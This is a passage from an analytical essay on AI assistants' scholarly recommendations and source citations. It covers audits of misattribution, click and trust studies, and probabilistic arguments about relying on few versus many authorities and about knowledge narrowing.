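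The third audit, by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), tested 43 models, varying the language, location and role in the prompt and the field and seniority of the scholars requested. They conclude that the user's location mainly affects how diverse a list is. Prompts set in Japan produced accurate lists of very similar scholars, most of them highly productive, while prompts set in South Africa produced less accurate lists. A South African editor looking for a reviewer may therefore get worse help than a Japanese one from the same model.

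Other work seems to contradict the findings on ethnicity and country. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked models for 50 papers and 50 scholars in a field. According to a summary in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), the recommendations were less skewed by gender, ethnicity and country than real citations. The baseline may explain the difference. If a group wrote 40% of a field's papers but received 20% of its citations, a model that gave it 25% of recommendations would be fairer than human citations, but the group's share of recommendations would still be far below its share of papers.

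### Research assistants that search

Everything on reference suggestions so far concerns models working from memory, but many AI research assistants now search the literature. Searching may not reduce the skew towards famous work, though it should help some obscure papers, because a model can recommend a paper it has never seen if a search returns it.

The available evidence suggests that web search slightly increases concentration in the experts that models recommend. When Espín-Noboa and Méndez gave two Gemini 2.5 models web search, the recommended names were at least as accurate as before, but the lists became less diverse by gender and ethnicity, and the scholars' careers became more alike. They suggest this happens because senior scholars and those in rich countries tend to be more visible online. Searching a database of publications might give a different result.

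Nobody seems to have compared the citation counts of the papers that the same model suggests with and without web search. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search but measured only its tone, which remained as uncritical as before.

The design of research assistants gives reasons to expect effects in both directions. The system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* reads a whole paper, writes search queries, collects an initial set of papers, follows citation links from those to others, and then ranks everything it has found. This found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as an ordinary keyword search. Following links favours much-cited work, though. Suppose the system starts with 20 papers, each of which has a 30% chance of citing a famous paper and a 2% chance of citing an obscure one. The chance that at least one link leads to each is:

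Famous paper: 1 − 0.7²⁰ = 99.9%

Obscure paper: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

The famous paper is almost certain to reach the final ranking, but a 33% chance may be a great improvement for the obscure paper if the model would otherwise never have recalled it. Whether either paper is then recommended depends on how the system ranks its candidates. When Jinadu and colleagues swapped prestige details between papers without changing titles or abstracts, 2,328 of 5,940 recommendations changed. A model given citation counts and journal names could therefore undo much of the benefit of a wider search. Ranking papers by their text alone would avoid that particular problem.

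### Feedback from recommendations to citations

If researchers follow these recommendations, famous papers will gain citations, and later models will learn from the result. Suppose a paper has 10% of the citations in a small field but gets 15% of models' recommendations. A fifth of new citations follow the recommendations, and the rest follow existing shares:

Share of new citations = (0.2 × 15%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 11%

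Without the recommendations it would have been 10%. The extra percentage point seems small, and its long-term effect depends on what happens next:

- If models always recommend the paper at 1.5 times its share of *all* citations to date, the old citations slow the change. By the time the field's total has doubled, the paper's share is only about 10.7%.
- If people and models follow the *latest* round of citations instead, the gain compounds, from 10% to 11% to 12.1%, and passes 20% after eight rounds.
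- If the paper's share of recommendations stays at 15% however many citations it gains, its share of citations can never exceed 15%.

The example assumes that researchers accept recommendations in proportion to how often models make them, and that they would otherwise have cited papers in proportion to their existing share of citations. It also leaves out new papers, which take citations from old ones, and researchers who check a suggestion and reject it.

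The fifth is an invented figure too. Invented references have turned up in published papers, so some researchers clearly copy suggestions unchecked, but that doesn't show how many real citations began as a model's recommendation. Nobody appears to have measured the feedback. Algaba and colleagues warned of it in their machine learning study and called for research that follows real use over time.

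A study of whether models' recommendations increase citations would have to account for models recommending papers that people were going to cite anyway. It could pair papers of the same age, field and citation history, where models often recommend one and rarely the other, and test whether the citation gap between them widens more than it did for similar pairs before researchers started using these models.

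## Whether a citation gives an institution influence over readers

A scholar whom models recommend may gain citations. What a newspaper or health agency gains from a citation in an AI answer is less obvious. Readers might visit its website, come to recognise its name or trust it more, and it might control what the answer attributes to it. It can gain some of these benefits without the others. For example, an agency could shape what thousands of people believe about measles without any of them visiting its website, or an answer could credit it with advice it never gave.

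### Visits

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that people clicked a cited source in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. This often-quoted figure comes from tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI Overview.

The figure is approximate because Pew didn't see the pages its participants saw. It reran the searches in April and recorded only the first three links in each summary, so it could have missed clicks on later links. But if a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary's link, which pushes the figure up.

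Pew also found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not need to open a page anyway.

A newer experiment deals with that problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 who installed a Chrome extension. The extension removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants in this group and the control group noticed no change or weren't sure.

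| Type of search | Clicks to outside sites per search, overviews visible | Clicks per search, overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Almost all the drop came from searches with the overview at the top of the page. The small difference in the second row could be due to chance, which is expected because the extension didn't change those pages.

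Agarwal and Sen add that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is a share of clicks, whereas Pew's 1% is a share of visits, so the two can't be compared directly. If the 8% refers only to pages with an overview, it amounts to 0.08 × 0.38, or about three clicks per 100 overviews. If it refers to all results pages, it is closer to ten. Either rate is higher than Pew's, but an overview cites about nine sources on average, so a typical source could expect at most about one visit for every 100 overviews that cite it. (All the participants used Chrome on a computer, and people on phones may behave differently.)

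Losing visits hurts a newspaper more than a health agency, because the newspaper earns money from them. But readers also have to visit the source to learn what an answer left out. Someone who reads only an overview that cites the CDC on autism won't see the asterisk in the heading of the CDC's page or the footnote that explains it.

### Recognition

AI answers often make it difficult for readers who don't click a citation to notice the institution's name. Google hides most of an overview's sources until the user asks for them, and most answers in the Canadian news audit didn't name a Canadian source in the text.

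Answers can also name the wrong institution. Researchers at Columbia Journalism School's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

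Some tools linked to copies of articles on Yahoo News or AOL, so those sites got the credit instead of the original publisher. Perplexity's paid version cited republished copies for three of the Texas Tribune's ten excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper.

The test is now mainly of historical interest, since companies have replaced the models behind these tools. Its task was also unusual, because few people paste in a quotation and ask who published it. The test showed that these tools can credit one organisation with another's reporting, but not how often this happens today.

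Readers may take little notice of a cited institution even when its name is correct and visible. Visitors to AI Search Arena showed no clear preference for answers that cited news outlets of a particular quality or political leaning. Researchers could test recognition directly by showing people a list of cited and uncited institutions a day after they read an answer and asking which ones the answer had cited.

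### Trust

The best evidence on trust comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In March and April 2024, the researchers showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links to sources. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five scores after reversing the one for bias.

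Links raised the average trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points. When the researchers randomly reshuffled participants among the groups, a difference in trust at least as large appeared only 3% of the time, so the effect on trust is probably real. But it is small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Highlighting the statements that Google's search did or didn't support lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger change than links produced.

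The more striking finding is that bad links made no detectable difference. Li and Aral tested this on seven of the nine questions. For each participant in the group with links, three of those seven answers contained one link that was either broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was 0.021 points lower than in the others, with a standard error of 0.014:

95% range = −0.021 ± 1.96 × 0.014 ≈ −0.048 to 0.006

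A bad link may therefore have cancelled none of the gain from having links, or about half of it. The researchers used irrelevant links on only two questions, and the range for those links alone, −0.138 to 0.120, is too wide to show whether readers noticed them.

Li and Aral conclude that citations increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. But the other links in each altered answer still worked, so their experiment suggests only that people rarely notice one bad link among several good ones. It doesn't show that an answer with only false sources would be as convincing as one with real ones.

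Two of the answers already had wrong links and did not need altering. One, from Google, listed a booster every ten years as recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Li and Aral left both answers out of the comparison because neither had an accurate version to compare it with.

The experiment also measured trust in the answer, not in the institutions behind the links. The benefit it found went to the company that wrote the answer. The institutions may share the blame when an answer is wrong, though. In a BBC survey, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. People don't always behave as they predict in surveys, but if they do, a newspaper whose name makes an AI answer slightly more credible will lose some readers' trust when that answer is wrong.

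### Claims made in an institution's name

The BBC survey appeared alongside *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger test of what assistants do with broadcasters' journalism. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages during May and June 2025. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers.

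| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Twenty percent of all answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and some of these also had sourcing problems. Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems. The 31% also includes answers that gave no source, so it isn't the rate at which assistants attributed false claims to broadcasters.

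Radio France, a public broadcaster, asked Gemini in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that he allegedly had, "according to" Radio France, and quoted a crude joke as evidence. The joke came from a satirical programme, Gemini had altered the wording, and the link led to a Telegraph video. Anyone who didn't click the link would have thought that Radio France had reported the joke as news.

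The broadcasters had an interest in the result, and their own journalists judged the answers. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most users don't do. This made it easier to study how assistants treat those sources, but may have led the assistants to cite pages that didn't fit the question. The results suggest some improvement. Among answers about the BBC's journalism, the share with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in this one. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

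*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) covers newer models and many more subjects. It put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange websites to ten models from five companies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 61.2% were fully supported and 30.6% failed, mostly because the judge couldn't find the main claim on the page. In the remaining 8.2%, the sentence exaggerated or contradicted the page, which the paper oddly doesn't count as a failure.

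| Model | Citations to official institutions | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.2% | 44.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 19.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 19.3% | 42.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 15.8% | 34.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 12.3% |
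| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 13.1% |

The models that cited official institutions most often were also among the least faithful to their sources. If each model's failure rate was the same for every type of source, about 24 of every 100 GPT-5 citations pointed to an official institution's page that contained the attributed claim, and about 18 pointed to one that did not. For Claude Haiku, the figures were about 11 and 2.

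Part of this pattern may come from the method. Official pages often present information in tables, and a model that draws a conclusion from a table can fail the test even if it is right. One of the study's own examples illustrates this. A user asked what definition of "significant" would make it true that 99% of people infected with Covid-19 have no significant illness. GPT-5 replied that about 99.4% did not die, and cited an archived CDC page. The figure 99.4% isn't on that page, so the judge classed the claim as fabricated. But the page does estimate that there were 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths between February 2020 and September 2021:

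1 − (921,000 ÷ 146,600,000) ≈ 99.4%

GPT-5's figure is therefore a correct calculation from the CDC's numbers. Some of the 30.6% must be cases like this, in which the answer doesn't misinform anyone. But the CDC's page doesn't give that percentage. The same sentence also included the opinion that death is "a trivially narrow standard" for significant illness, which a reader could easily attribute to the CDC.

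### How the company and the institution share the power

An AI assistant can cite an institution for a claim the institution never made, and the institution usually can't prevent it. The institution writes its own page, but the company that makes the assistant decides which parts to use and how to word the sentence before the link. Few readers open the page, so they usually see only the company's wording.

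Two assistants could cite the CDC's page on autism for opposite positions, since it contains both the old claim and its retraction. Both answers would show the agency's name and link.

Perplexity's two models shared a search system and cited official institutions at similar rates, but the reasoning model's citations failed about half as often. This suggests that Perplexity can change how accurately it represents the institutions it cites by choosing which model to offer. An institution can make its page clearer, block the crawler or complain, but none of these gives it control over what the assistant writes about it.

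An institution still affects what readers believe when an answer closely follows its page, even if nobody clicks the link or notices the name. A health agency might consider that a success, though a newspaper might see little value in it. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 61.2% of citations fully supported the claims they were attached to. That is probably an upper limit on how often the answers followed the cited pages, because a model can also write a claim from memory and then find a page that agrees with it.

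### Whether unread citations still keep companies honest

Citations can be useful even if most people never open them. Few readers check the footnotes in a history book, but the author knows that a reviewer might. Similarly, when a company publishes its assistant's sources, journalists, academics and the cited institutions can use them to catch mistakes. The studies by the EBU and by Seo and colleagues depended on having these sources to check. Without citations, Radio France would have had more trouble showing that the link in Gemini's answer led somewhere else.

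The comparison with a book fails because every reader of a book sees the same footnotes, while an assistant often writes a new answer for each person. If 1% of readers open a particular source, the chance that at least one of a book's 500 readers opens it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. If only one person sees an assistant's citation, the chance that anyone opens it is 1%. A reader can also open a page without checking it. In Li and Aral's experiment, people spent longest on the first answer, but they didn't trust it detectably less if it contained a bad link.

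Readers can't check some of the sources that assistants cite. GPT-5 cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment at a web address that had stopped working in June 2025, months before the study. Between 2% and 16% of each model's citations led to pages that the researchers classed as unreachable, with the highest rates for Google's models. Readers may also find that a claim is missing from a page that has changed since the assistant read it, and be unable to tell whether the claim was ever there.

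Outside checks work better for measuring a system's overall error rate. If 30% of an assistant's citations are wrong, a random sample of 900 is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points. A company has a reason to improve if it expects such audits and expects customers or regulators to care about the results. The fall from 51% to 37% in the BBC's two studies is consistent with this, though the models might have improved anyway.

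The EBU wants AI companies to publish their own results regularly, by language and by market. That would make it easier to compare companies and harder for them to neglect smaller languages. It would be less useful to an institution that an assistant has misquoted. Radio France found Gemini's mistake because it asked Gemini the question itself, and it can't see what Gemini told anyone else.

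## When reliance on few authorities helps and when it harms

Better audits would show whether assistants quote institutions correctly, but not whether they should rely on so few of them. An assistant that represented the CDC, Reuters and the Cleveland Clinic perfectly would still repeat their mistakes. Citing more sources would help only if the additional ones are good enough and don't make the same mistakes.

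### What a layperson can check

Most people can't check most claims about medicine, law or the climate for themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree without becoming an expert too. Goldman, a philosopher, discusses five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the novice looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
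| Arguments | One expert answers the other's points and gets no answer in return | Polished debaters can seem better informed than they are |
| Agreement | Other experts take the same side | They may be repeating one another |
| Credentials | Degrees, accreditation and ratings from people in the field | A whole field can share a bias |
| Interests | One expert stands to gain from the answer | Often both do |
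| Track record | Earlier claims turned out to be right | The novice can seldom look it up in time |

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because claims that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right must have some special knowledge, even if the novice has no idea what it is. Track records work well for judging expertise in eclipses and car repairs, but less well for the long-term effects of a diet, which no single person can observe.

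Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a novice would still be right to consider who funded a report.

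An AI answer usually gives the reader an institution's name, which is a credential, and little else from this list. The assistant could look up a source's funding and past errors in seconds. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models they tested barely distinguished reliable news sites from unreliable ones, so we shouldn't assume that assistants already do this.

### The case for a few good sources

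Good authorities are scarce. Few organisations can run a national disease register or keep reporters in forty countries, so an assistant that spread its citations evenly among organisations would have to cite many worse sources.

An assistant might consult five sources on a yes-or-no question, one that is right 97% of the time and four that are right 60% of the time, all with independent errors. If it gave each source one vote, it would be right only 81% of the time. It would do better to ignore the four weaker sources. Even if all four contradicted the good source, their combined evidence would favor their answer by only about 5 to 1 (1.5⁴), while the good source's evidence would favor its answer by about 32 to 1.

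In a case like this, a careful assistant should concentrate its citations on a few sources. Citing more widely may bring in less reliable ones. In the 2026 audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the assistant that spread its citations most widely also cited the most AI-generated pages.

### Average accuracy and shared error

The best-known argument for consulting many sources is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) reviews it and its later versions. The theorem concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally reliable and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%.

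With five sources that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is:

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 94.2%

Each source must be better than chance. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time, and adding more such sources would lower that figure further.

One excellent institution is hard to beat on average accuracy. A single source that is right 97% of the time is more accurate than the five sources combined. Seven sources that are each right 80% of the time would reach 96.7%, and it would take nine to exceed 97%.

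The comparison changes if we count how many people are wrong at once. If a million people all rely on the 97% source, they are all wrong together on 3% of questions. If they instead split into five equal groups, each relying on a different 80% source, everyone is wrong only when all five sources fail, on 0.032% of questions (0.2⁵).

But those five groups pay heavily for this protection. On an average question 200,000 people are wrong, compared with 30,000 if everyone uses the better source. Splitting up is worthwhile only if a universal error does a lot of extra damage. Let D be that extra damage, measured in units of the harm from a million separate mistakes. The two arrangements are equally bad when:

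0.03 × (1 + D) = 0.2 + (0.00032 × D)

D is then about 5.7, so everyone being wrong together would have to do nearly six times as much harm as the individual mistakes do. For a film's release date or a recipe, it doesn't. For a dangerous side effect of a common drug, it might, because if every patient, doctor and reporter trusts the same mistaken answer, nobody has a reason to check it.

An assistant can read all six sources instead of choosing between these arrangements. If it follows the 97% source except when at least four of the other five contradict it, it will be right 98.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.4%. Weaker sources that would be a poor replacement for the best one are still a useful check on it, provided that their errors really are independent.

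### Sources that copy one another

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's conditions to meet. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it is in tension with competence. If five newspapers never used the same studies, official figures or agency reports, their errors would be more independent, but their reporters would also know much less.

The table shows what happens to the five 80% sources when some of them simply repeat another.

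| Sources | Majority is right | All are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent | 94.2% | 0.032% |
| Two share an origin, three independent | 89.6% | 0.16% |
| Three share an origin, two independent | 80% | 0.8% |
| All five share an origin | 80% | 20% |
| One better source | 97% | 3% |

Once three of the five share an origin, they always outvote the other two, so the majority is no more accurate than one source. An assistant that noticed the copying and counted those three as one would be right 89.6% of the time. When all five share an origin, the reader still sees five links, but they do worse than the 97% source on both measures and give none of the protection of several independent sources.

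Goldman gives a more general rule for when a second source adds anything. If source X supports a claim and source Y then agrees, the strength of their combined evidence is:

(chance that X supports the claim if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y then agrees if it is true ÷ chance if it is false)

If X is right 80% of the time, the odds that one of its claims is true are 4 to 1. Suppose a website, Y, reprints 40% of X's claims without checking any of them. Y is as likely to reprint a false claim as a true one, so its agreement adds no evidence, even though it doesn't copy everything. If Y instead checks X's claims and repeats 90% of the true ones but only 30% of the false ones, it is three times as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, and its agreement raises the odds to 12 to 1. A newspaper that questions an agency's announcement before printing it therefore adds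 evidence, even though it got the story from the agency.

AI makes copying harder to detect. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a simulation study of models that retrieve their own earlier output, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and bases an article on its list. If the writer composes every sentence, a program that detects AI-generated text would find nothing, but an assistant that later cites the article is citing a model's answer. Writers have long copied from Google's top results, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce such articles in bulk.

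### Fewer people to notice a mistake

Shared sources can also affect whether anyone gathers the evidence that would expose an error. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists who choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each scientist sees their own results and some colleagues' results, then uses whichever method looks better. In some conditions, the community was more likely to settle on the better method when scientists saw fewer of one another's results.

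Early results can mislead. If an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 55%, the new treatment still has a 26% chance of curing four or fewer patients in a trial of ten. If every laboratory hears about such a poor result and goes back to the old treatment, no one collects any more data on the new one. A laboratory that hasn't heard may carry on long enough to discover that the new treatment is better. But a poorly connected community also takes longer to agree when the early results are right.

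*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, reran such models with different settings and found that this benefit of having fewer connections was not robust. The benefit also depends on the assumption that scientists never test a method they currently think is worse, whereas a real funder can pay someone to do so. The models are therefore a weak argument for withholding information from researchers. They better support keeping some researchers at work on unpopular ideas, which is harder if they all ask the same assistant what to read and it suggests the same famous papers. Relying on the same sources matters much less for a parent with a question about measles, because the parent isn't doing research.

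Shared advice can cause a different problem when people compete for the same thing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, even though its own evaluator might have found someone better.

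The main theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did.

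The loss can be as small as about 4% in one example with three candidates and about 0.2% in another with three firms. It disappears if the algorithm is much better than the humans, and it never arises in one standard model of ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

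The theorem applies to the search for experts. If two journal editors ask the same assistant for a reviewer, both may approach the same eminent physicist, and whoever approaches the physicist second has to take the next name on the list. Neither editor learns about the younger specialist whom a separate search might have found. The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary factual questions, because one person's believing a true claim doesn't stop others from believing it too.

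### Capture and missing knowledge

Relying on one body also gives whoever controls it power over everyone's answers, as the CDC's autism page showed. Relying on several offers some protection but gives a campaigner more targets. If each of five independent bodies has a 2% chance of capture in a given year, the chance of at least one being captured is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the chance of all five being captured is practically zero. If they all belong to one department, the chance of all five being captured could be 2%.

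Some relevant knowledge never reaches an institution. Goldman notes that some feminist philosophers worry that a field which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to collect some kinds of evidence, or to see why it matters. Patients may notice a side effect before any agency records it, and residents may know that a council's pool was full every weekend. An assistant that cites only the agency or the council leaves these people out even when they are right.

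Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses suggests that AI assistants could choose additional sources by checking whether each was in a position to know about the specific claim. A juror who didn't see a crime can still ask whether a witness was there and had good eyesight. Similarly, a swimmer is a good source on how busy the pool was, but not on the council's pension costs. This would be better than including everyone who disagrees, since most people who contradict an agency about drug safety know less than it does.

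### One body, several bodies or a disagreement

When an assistant chooses what to cite, the number of sources matters less than what each one adds. One body is enough when it is clearly better than the alternatives and the question isn't about its own conduct. The worst choice is to cite several sources that share an origin without mentioning it, because the evidence then looks stronger than it is. If five independent sources that are each right 80% of the time all agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. If four of them copied the fifth, the odds are 4 to 1. The assistant could avoid misleading readers by telling them that five newspapers carried the claim and all of them got it from one agency.

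Reporting disagreement can mislead as badly as omitting it if it creates false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. If five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, they will disagree on 67% of questions. The majority will be right on most of those questions, but an assistant that reported every disagreement would present them all as controversies.

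| Split among five sources | How often it occurs | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80% |

"Experts disagree" summarizes the last row fairly but not the middle row, where the odds are 64 to 1. Readers need to know how the sources divide and whether those on each side reached their views independently.

The number of people who hold a view is not enough to show whether to trust it. Goldman argues that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how the two groups form their beliefs would still have no reason to favour the creationists. The creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions, so each additional one adds less evidence. An assistant that searched the web for views on evolution and gave each view space in proportion to the pages it found could make the mistake of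 relying on numbers alone, and anyone could gain more space by publishing more pages.

On vaccines and autism, giving the CDC's new wording as much space as the medical societies' position would be false balance, because the change wasn't based on any new study. One sentence on the CDC's dissent is enough.

### Measured and modelled narrowing

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether AI is narrowing what the public knows. Some measure what AI models produce or what people read, but the most alarming results come from mathematical models.

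In the largest measurement, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each, and split the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated how many equally common claims would give the same diversity, much as dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives a number of equal-sized outlets. Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621, but Google's top 40 pages scored at least 3,110.

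Letting models retrieve web pages raised their average diversity score from about 940 to about 1,600, so the sources an assistant fetches make a large difference. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. These scores indicate what a whole population might see, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages or asks 200 versions of a question. They count false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score isn't always better.

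The same study offers evidence on whose knowledge the models leave out. It compared their claims about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five countries and did not match the local version better for any. The prompts were in English, so this may not hold for someone who asks in Hindi or Arabic.

Readers' behaviour is harder to measure, but in the best experiment, AI answers spread readers' attention more evenly across topics. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 people who searched the Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. Some saw only the usual results, while others also saw an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The answers increased consumption of the most widely read topics by 69%, but the ten most popular topics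 fell from 41.1% to 36.7% of everything the group consumed.

The result depends on counting an answer as read once it appears on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics each person read didn't differ significantly between the groups. The experiment also can't show what happens to the range of publishers, because every article came from the Washington Post. The researchers point out that people could read about more topics while relying on fewer sources.

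*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares how often models mention different solutions to climate change before and after the training that turns them into assistants. It reports that a model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range of solutions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research as a whole concentrated on areas with plenty of data. The study includes many kinds of AI over several decades, so it provides little evidence about assistants in particular.

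The most pessimistic forecast comes from a model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). It rests on the assumption that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who solves a problem on a public forum helps the next person who has it. In the model, if AI gives people good enough personal advice, they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks.

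Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one line:

Next year's knowledge = (1 − share lost each year) × this year's knowledge + (contribution rate × effort)

Suppose a tenth of the stock of general knowledge becomes obsolete each year, and each unit of effort adds 0.1 to it. An effort of 0.8 then keeps the stock at 0.8. If AI halves the effort, the stock gradually falls to 0.4. In the full model it can fall further, because effort becomes less worthwhile as general knowledge declines, so people try even less. Total collapse requires both very accurate AI and people who cut their effort sharply in response.

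Nobody has measured how sharply people cut their contributions to public knowledge when they use AI assistants. The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats, or put the time they saved into other work that adds to public knowledge. Either would make a collapse of public knowledge less likely than the decline suggests.

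Models can also learn from text written by models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) adds this kind of copying to a mathematical model of people who copy from AI. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests keeping a variety of models in use as a possible safeguard. Search systems already vary somewhat. Huang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the 100 domains that OpenAI's search model cited most were also in Google's top 100.

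*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the model closest to the question of relying on a few authorities. In the model, people start with their own imperfect information and repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI system also averages everyone's beliefs, giving some people more weight than others, and feeds the result back to them. The weights can distort what everyone ends up believing. Suppose ten people's estimates average 50, but two of them guess 80 and post so much that together they get half the weight. The system's first answer is then about 61.

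The paper compares a single global system with local ones that each learn from people who know a particular topic, as a town newspaper might. The local systems improve learning in every case the model allows, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The model assumes that no new information arrives after the start, so a global assistant that kept finding fresh reporting might do better. But it can do better on a local topic, such as a council's decision to close a pool, only if someone still reports from the meeting.
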